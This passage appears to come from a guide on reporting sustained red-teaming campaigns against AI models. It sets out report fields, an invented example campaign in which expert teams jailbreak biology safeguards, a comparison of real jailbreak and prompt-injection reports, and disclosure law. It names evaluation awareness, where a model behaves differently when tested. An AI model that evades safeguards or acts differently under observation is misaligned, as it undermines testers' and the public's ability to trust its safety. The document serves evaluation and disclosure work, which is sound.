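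| Grader | Who or what graded, and its error rates against human labels | Grading errors can hide successes or invent them | McCaslin and colleagues; ISED. Error rates in both directions: proposed here |
| Results | Success rates at several attempt counts, with 95% intervals | Readers can see how much persistence helps | Intervals: ISED. Attempt counts: Beyer and colleagues |
| Successes | Each confirmed success, its severity, and the effort behind it | An average can hide one universal jailbreak | Record: *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. Listing all of them: proposed here |
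| What was not tried | Missing attacks, languages and products, and weaknesses left unexploited | Failed attacks are no evidence about attacks nobody made | Unexploited weaknesses: *AI Security Priorities*. The rest: proposed here |
| Control over publication | Who paid, who could edit or block the report, and any unreported runs | Readers may be seeing only the best result | *Evaluation Cards*; ISED |
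| Expiry | An end date, and the changes that would bring it forward | New jailbreaks and new versions make old results unreliable | Reassessment: AI Security Institute. End date: proposed here |

Some of these fields look clerical but record settings that can change the result. Beyer and colleagues ran the same gradient attack on a Llama model with and without the usual system message. The attack succeeded 77% of the time with the message and 47% without it. A reader who didn't know the message was missing could mistake the lower figure for evidence of a better safeguard.

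Other people also drop fields when they summarise a result. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government press release, describes the UK AI Security Institute's comparison of two models, with one expert time for each, as a "roughly 40-fold improvement". Writers can guard against this by putting the attackers, the budget and the interval in the same sentence as the headline figure.

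A developer can fill in every field of a report and still have run a poor test. McCaslin and colleagues say the same of their own standard, which grades the quality of reporting, not the safety of the model. ISED warns that rigid templates can encourage gaming. For instance, a developer might list a large budget but spend most of it on attacks it knew would fail. A complete report at least gives an outside expert the information needed to notice such problems.

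### An invented campaign

The example below uses the biology claim and the sample plan from earlier. All the results are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact claim | For six months after release, a novice with an ordinary paid account and less than $30,000 needs at least 15 days of evasion to get useful answers to 60 of 150 questions, and at least 30 days for 120. Any red-teamer who beats either limit refutes the claim |
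| Version and settings | Version 4.2 with standard consumer settings and reasoning on, frozen throughout |
| Safeguards on | Refusals, input filter and output filter. Account bans off |
| Attackers | One attacking program and two separate teams of six experts, each paid $1,000 a day plus a bonus for every useful answer. Instructions in a private annex |
| Access | Outputs, filter scores and design documents. Experts repeated successful techniques from an ordinary account |
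| Budget | Planned: 360 person-days and 360,000 automated queries. Spent: 339 person-days, because one expert left after nine days, and 348,000 queries, because runs stopped when they succeeded |
| Attempts per request | Program: three runs of up to 800 queries, with a question counted as broken if any run succeeded. Experts: no limit |
| Adaptation | The program and the experts revised their attacks after each response |
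| Grader | A model, with specialists checking every answer it accepted. It missed 6 of 50 useful answers in a hand-labelled sample (12%; interval 5% to 24%) |
| Results | No safeguards: useful answers to 141 questions. Program: 6 questions after one run (4%; interval 1% to 9%) and 14 after three (9%; interval 5% to 15%). Experts: the fastest reached 60 in 19 days, and the highest total after 30 days was 82 |
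| Successes | Program: 14 individual answers, each in the private annex. Experts: three techniques that reached 60 answers, on days 19, 24 and 28. All three rated severe, since a novice who was shown the fastest one needed only four days |
| What was not tried | Languages other than English, images, and work split across several accounts |
| Control over publication | The developer paid for the campaign. It could delay the report by 30 days and remove prompts, but not change the findings. No unreported runs |
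| Expiry | Six months after release, or sooner if the model or a filter changes or one of the three techniques leaks |

A press office might summarise the campaign like this:

> Twelve leading experts and almost 350,000 automated queries failed to break the assistant's biology safeguards. Novices cannot use it to build a biological weapon.

The first sentence is wrong by most people's standards, because three experts got useful answers to at least 60 dangerous questions. It also counts the expert who left on day nine of the 15-day test. The second sentence omits the time limit and replaces a claim about answers with an untested claim about weapons.

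Grading errors are a less obvious problem. The fastest expert appears to have received the 60th useful answer on day 19, four days after the 15-day limit. But if the grader overlooked 12% of useful answers and the expert worked at a steady pace, the 60th came on about day 17. If the grader overlooked 24%, the upper end of the interval, it came on about day 14 and the claim would be false. Specialists could settle this by reading the answers that the grader rejected for that expert. The 30-day limit is safer, because even if the grader missed 24%, the highest total would be only about 108.

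The number of experts matters too. Eleven worked past day 15 without a recorded success inside the limit. If they had worked independently, the campaign would rule out, with 95% confidence, that more than 24% of similar experts could beat it. But the members of each team shared what they learned, so the campaign was closer to two trials than eleven, and two failures rule out only a success rate above 78%. The data support a much more cautious conclusion:

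> On the recorded scores, no expert beat either time limit. The fastest got 60 useful answers in 19 days, but the grader may have missed enough answers to put the true time below 15 days, so the 15-day limit is unconfirmed. Nobody came close enough to the 30-day limit for grading errors to matter. The results cover English text sent from single accounts. They expire six months after release, or sooner if the system changes or a technique leaks.

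### Three reports from 2026

The table uses the same standard to compare how much readers can learn from three real reports: the jailbreak section of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and two outside studies described earlier, FAR.AI's leaderboard study and Franco's preprint on Anthropic's models.

| Field | OpenAI's card | FAR.AI's study | Franco's preprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on | The model's own refusals only | The model and its provider's filters | The model as its provider serves it; account monitoring untested |
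| Attackers | Attacking models, some of them unused in training | Random combinations and one expert | Attacking programs |
| Adaptation | One fixed set and one adaptive multi-turn test | None | Fixed and adaptive attacks |
| Results by attempt count | Yes, for the multi-turn test | Only for plain requests | Partly, by step of one attack |
| Grader | No comparison with human labels | Misses 23.6% of successes, accepts 2.3% of failures | Four of five models must agree |
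| What readers can judge | Whether Astra's own refusals beat those of earlier models | Whether combinations of mostly public ideas are enough | Which attacks and subjects are the weak points |
| What they can't judge | How hard the finished product is to break | How the models resist attackers who adapt | How long an attacker's account would last |

In OpenAI's multi-turn test, the model succeeds on a budget of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. OpenAI also used attackers that it had kept out of Astra's training, so a good result is less likely to reflect memorised attacks. The card also has a dated change log, which includes OpenAI's correction of some health results on 22 September after it found a mistake in its setup.

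The fixed set is harder to interpret. Its prompts came from attacking models that OpenAI had told to jailbreak earlier GPT models, so, as OpenAI acknowledges, the older models' lower scores are expected. This effect can be large. Suppose two equally strong models each give in to 10% of attacks, but not all the same ones. If testers keep only the attacks that beat the older model, it will fail every time, while the newer one will fail only on the attacks that beat both. Keeping some attacking models out of training doesn't solve this problem if they also targeted the older models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI built those tests the same way, the gap probably overstates the improvement against new attacks.

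The card's prompt injection results show why readers need to know the number of attempts. The share of hidden instructions that the model resisted, averaged over queries, rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would still have a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and an 88% chance in 1,000.

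Many people will read only a summary. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra significantly more robust to jailbreaks but does not mention that the card's jailbreak tests ran without the production safeguards. This omission may make the product look weaker than it is. A second omission favours OpenAI. The card's version of the summary includes a sentence about how evaluation awareness limits the conduct tests, and the overview leaves it out.

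News reports are harder still to use. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the UK AI Security Institute's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This result refutes any claim that the chatbot never gives such help. But readers can't tell from the time alone what a less skilled attacker would need, how many requests the technique worked on, or whether the tips were useful.

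### What to withhold

The public report should leave out details that would help attackers more than readers, such as the prompts that worked, the transcripts of harmful answers and the exact weak points of a filter. ISED suggests three levels of disclosure: a public version that explains the result, a fuller one for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and the detailed findings for the developer that has to fix the problem.

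The public version can still describe each attack by its class, access, cost and result. Nearly everything in the example table could be public, because knowing that a technique reached 60 answers in 19 days is no use to an attacker who doesn't know the technique. Readers can learn something even from a heavily redacted test question. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example that hides the pathogen and the procedure but includes the question's difficulty, which was in the 54th percentile, so readers know it was not unusually easy.

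An outsider can read a private annex containing the details that remain secret and vouch for it. Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, developers lose no credit for leaving out sensitive information if they share it with an independent party, whose statement then appears in the report. The statement should list what the reviewer did. "We reran all three techniques and got the reported results" is far stronger evidence than "we reviewed the annex". Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* also recommends outside assessments to confirm safety claims, but only "where appropriate", which largely lets companies decide when to ask for one.

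Testers can also prove that nobody has rewritten the annex. *Evaluation Cards* covers whether a report uses cryptographic commitments, which work like fingerprints for files. The tester runs the file through a standard function and publishes the short string it produces. Anyone who later receives the file can repeat the calculation, and even a small change would produce a different string. If testers publish the fingerprint of their plan before the campaign, they can't secretly lower the threshold for success afterwards. The fingerprint doesn't show that the original file was truthful or complete.

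A third option is to hold back some attacks. ISED recommends keeping a large share of test data private, since developers might otherwise train on it, and says impartial outside bodies are well suited to hold it. An institute could rerun known jailbreaks on each new version, as 0DIN does, but keep them private and publish only the number that still work. But an institute with a working jailbreak for a dangerous subject ought to tell the developer. It could disclose the technique and keep some rewordings private for the retest. Once the institute uses these, the developer may see them in its logs, so the institute would need to replace them regularly.

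Withholding the name of the system is harder to justify. The New York Times agreed not to name a system that gave the institute's testers a recipe for a lethal mixture. This makes it harder for readers to exploit the weakness, but it also prevents customers from knowing whether they use the system. Withholding the name only for a fixed period, and telling regulators immediately, would limit that problem.

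Testers and developers should settle all this before the campaign, when neither knows whose reputation the results will hurt. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) recommends borrowing the rules of engagement from penetration testing. These rules define the scope and the reports the team will deliver. The company also has to keep the team informed about disclosure.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this documentation compulsory. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to conduct and document adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Annex XI requires a detailed description of how the provider carried out any internal or external adversarial testing. The description goes into technical documentation that the EU's AI Office can request but the provider doesn't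 have to publish. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the European Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does not list fields such as attempts per request or grader error, but the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, goes further. International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. In a sustained campaign, this would mean showing that the attacks and the grader worked properly, that the test resembled real use, and that another team could repeat it. Most of the fields above would help a company show this. Signatories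 also send the AI Office a report on each model, and they publish a summary, with sensitive parts removed, if the public needs one to assess or reduce systemic risk.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. When these larger developers release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The law does not require a sustained campaign, so a developer could comply without reporting most of the fields above.

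California's law allows something like a private annex. A company may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the removals as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A company that published the press office's summary above, while its own files recorded the 82 useful answers, might find it hard to show that the summary met both conditions.
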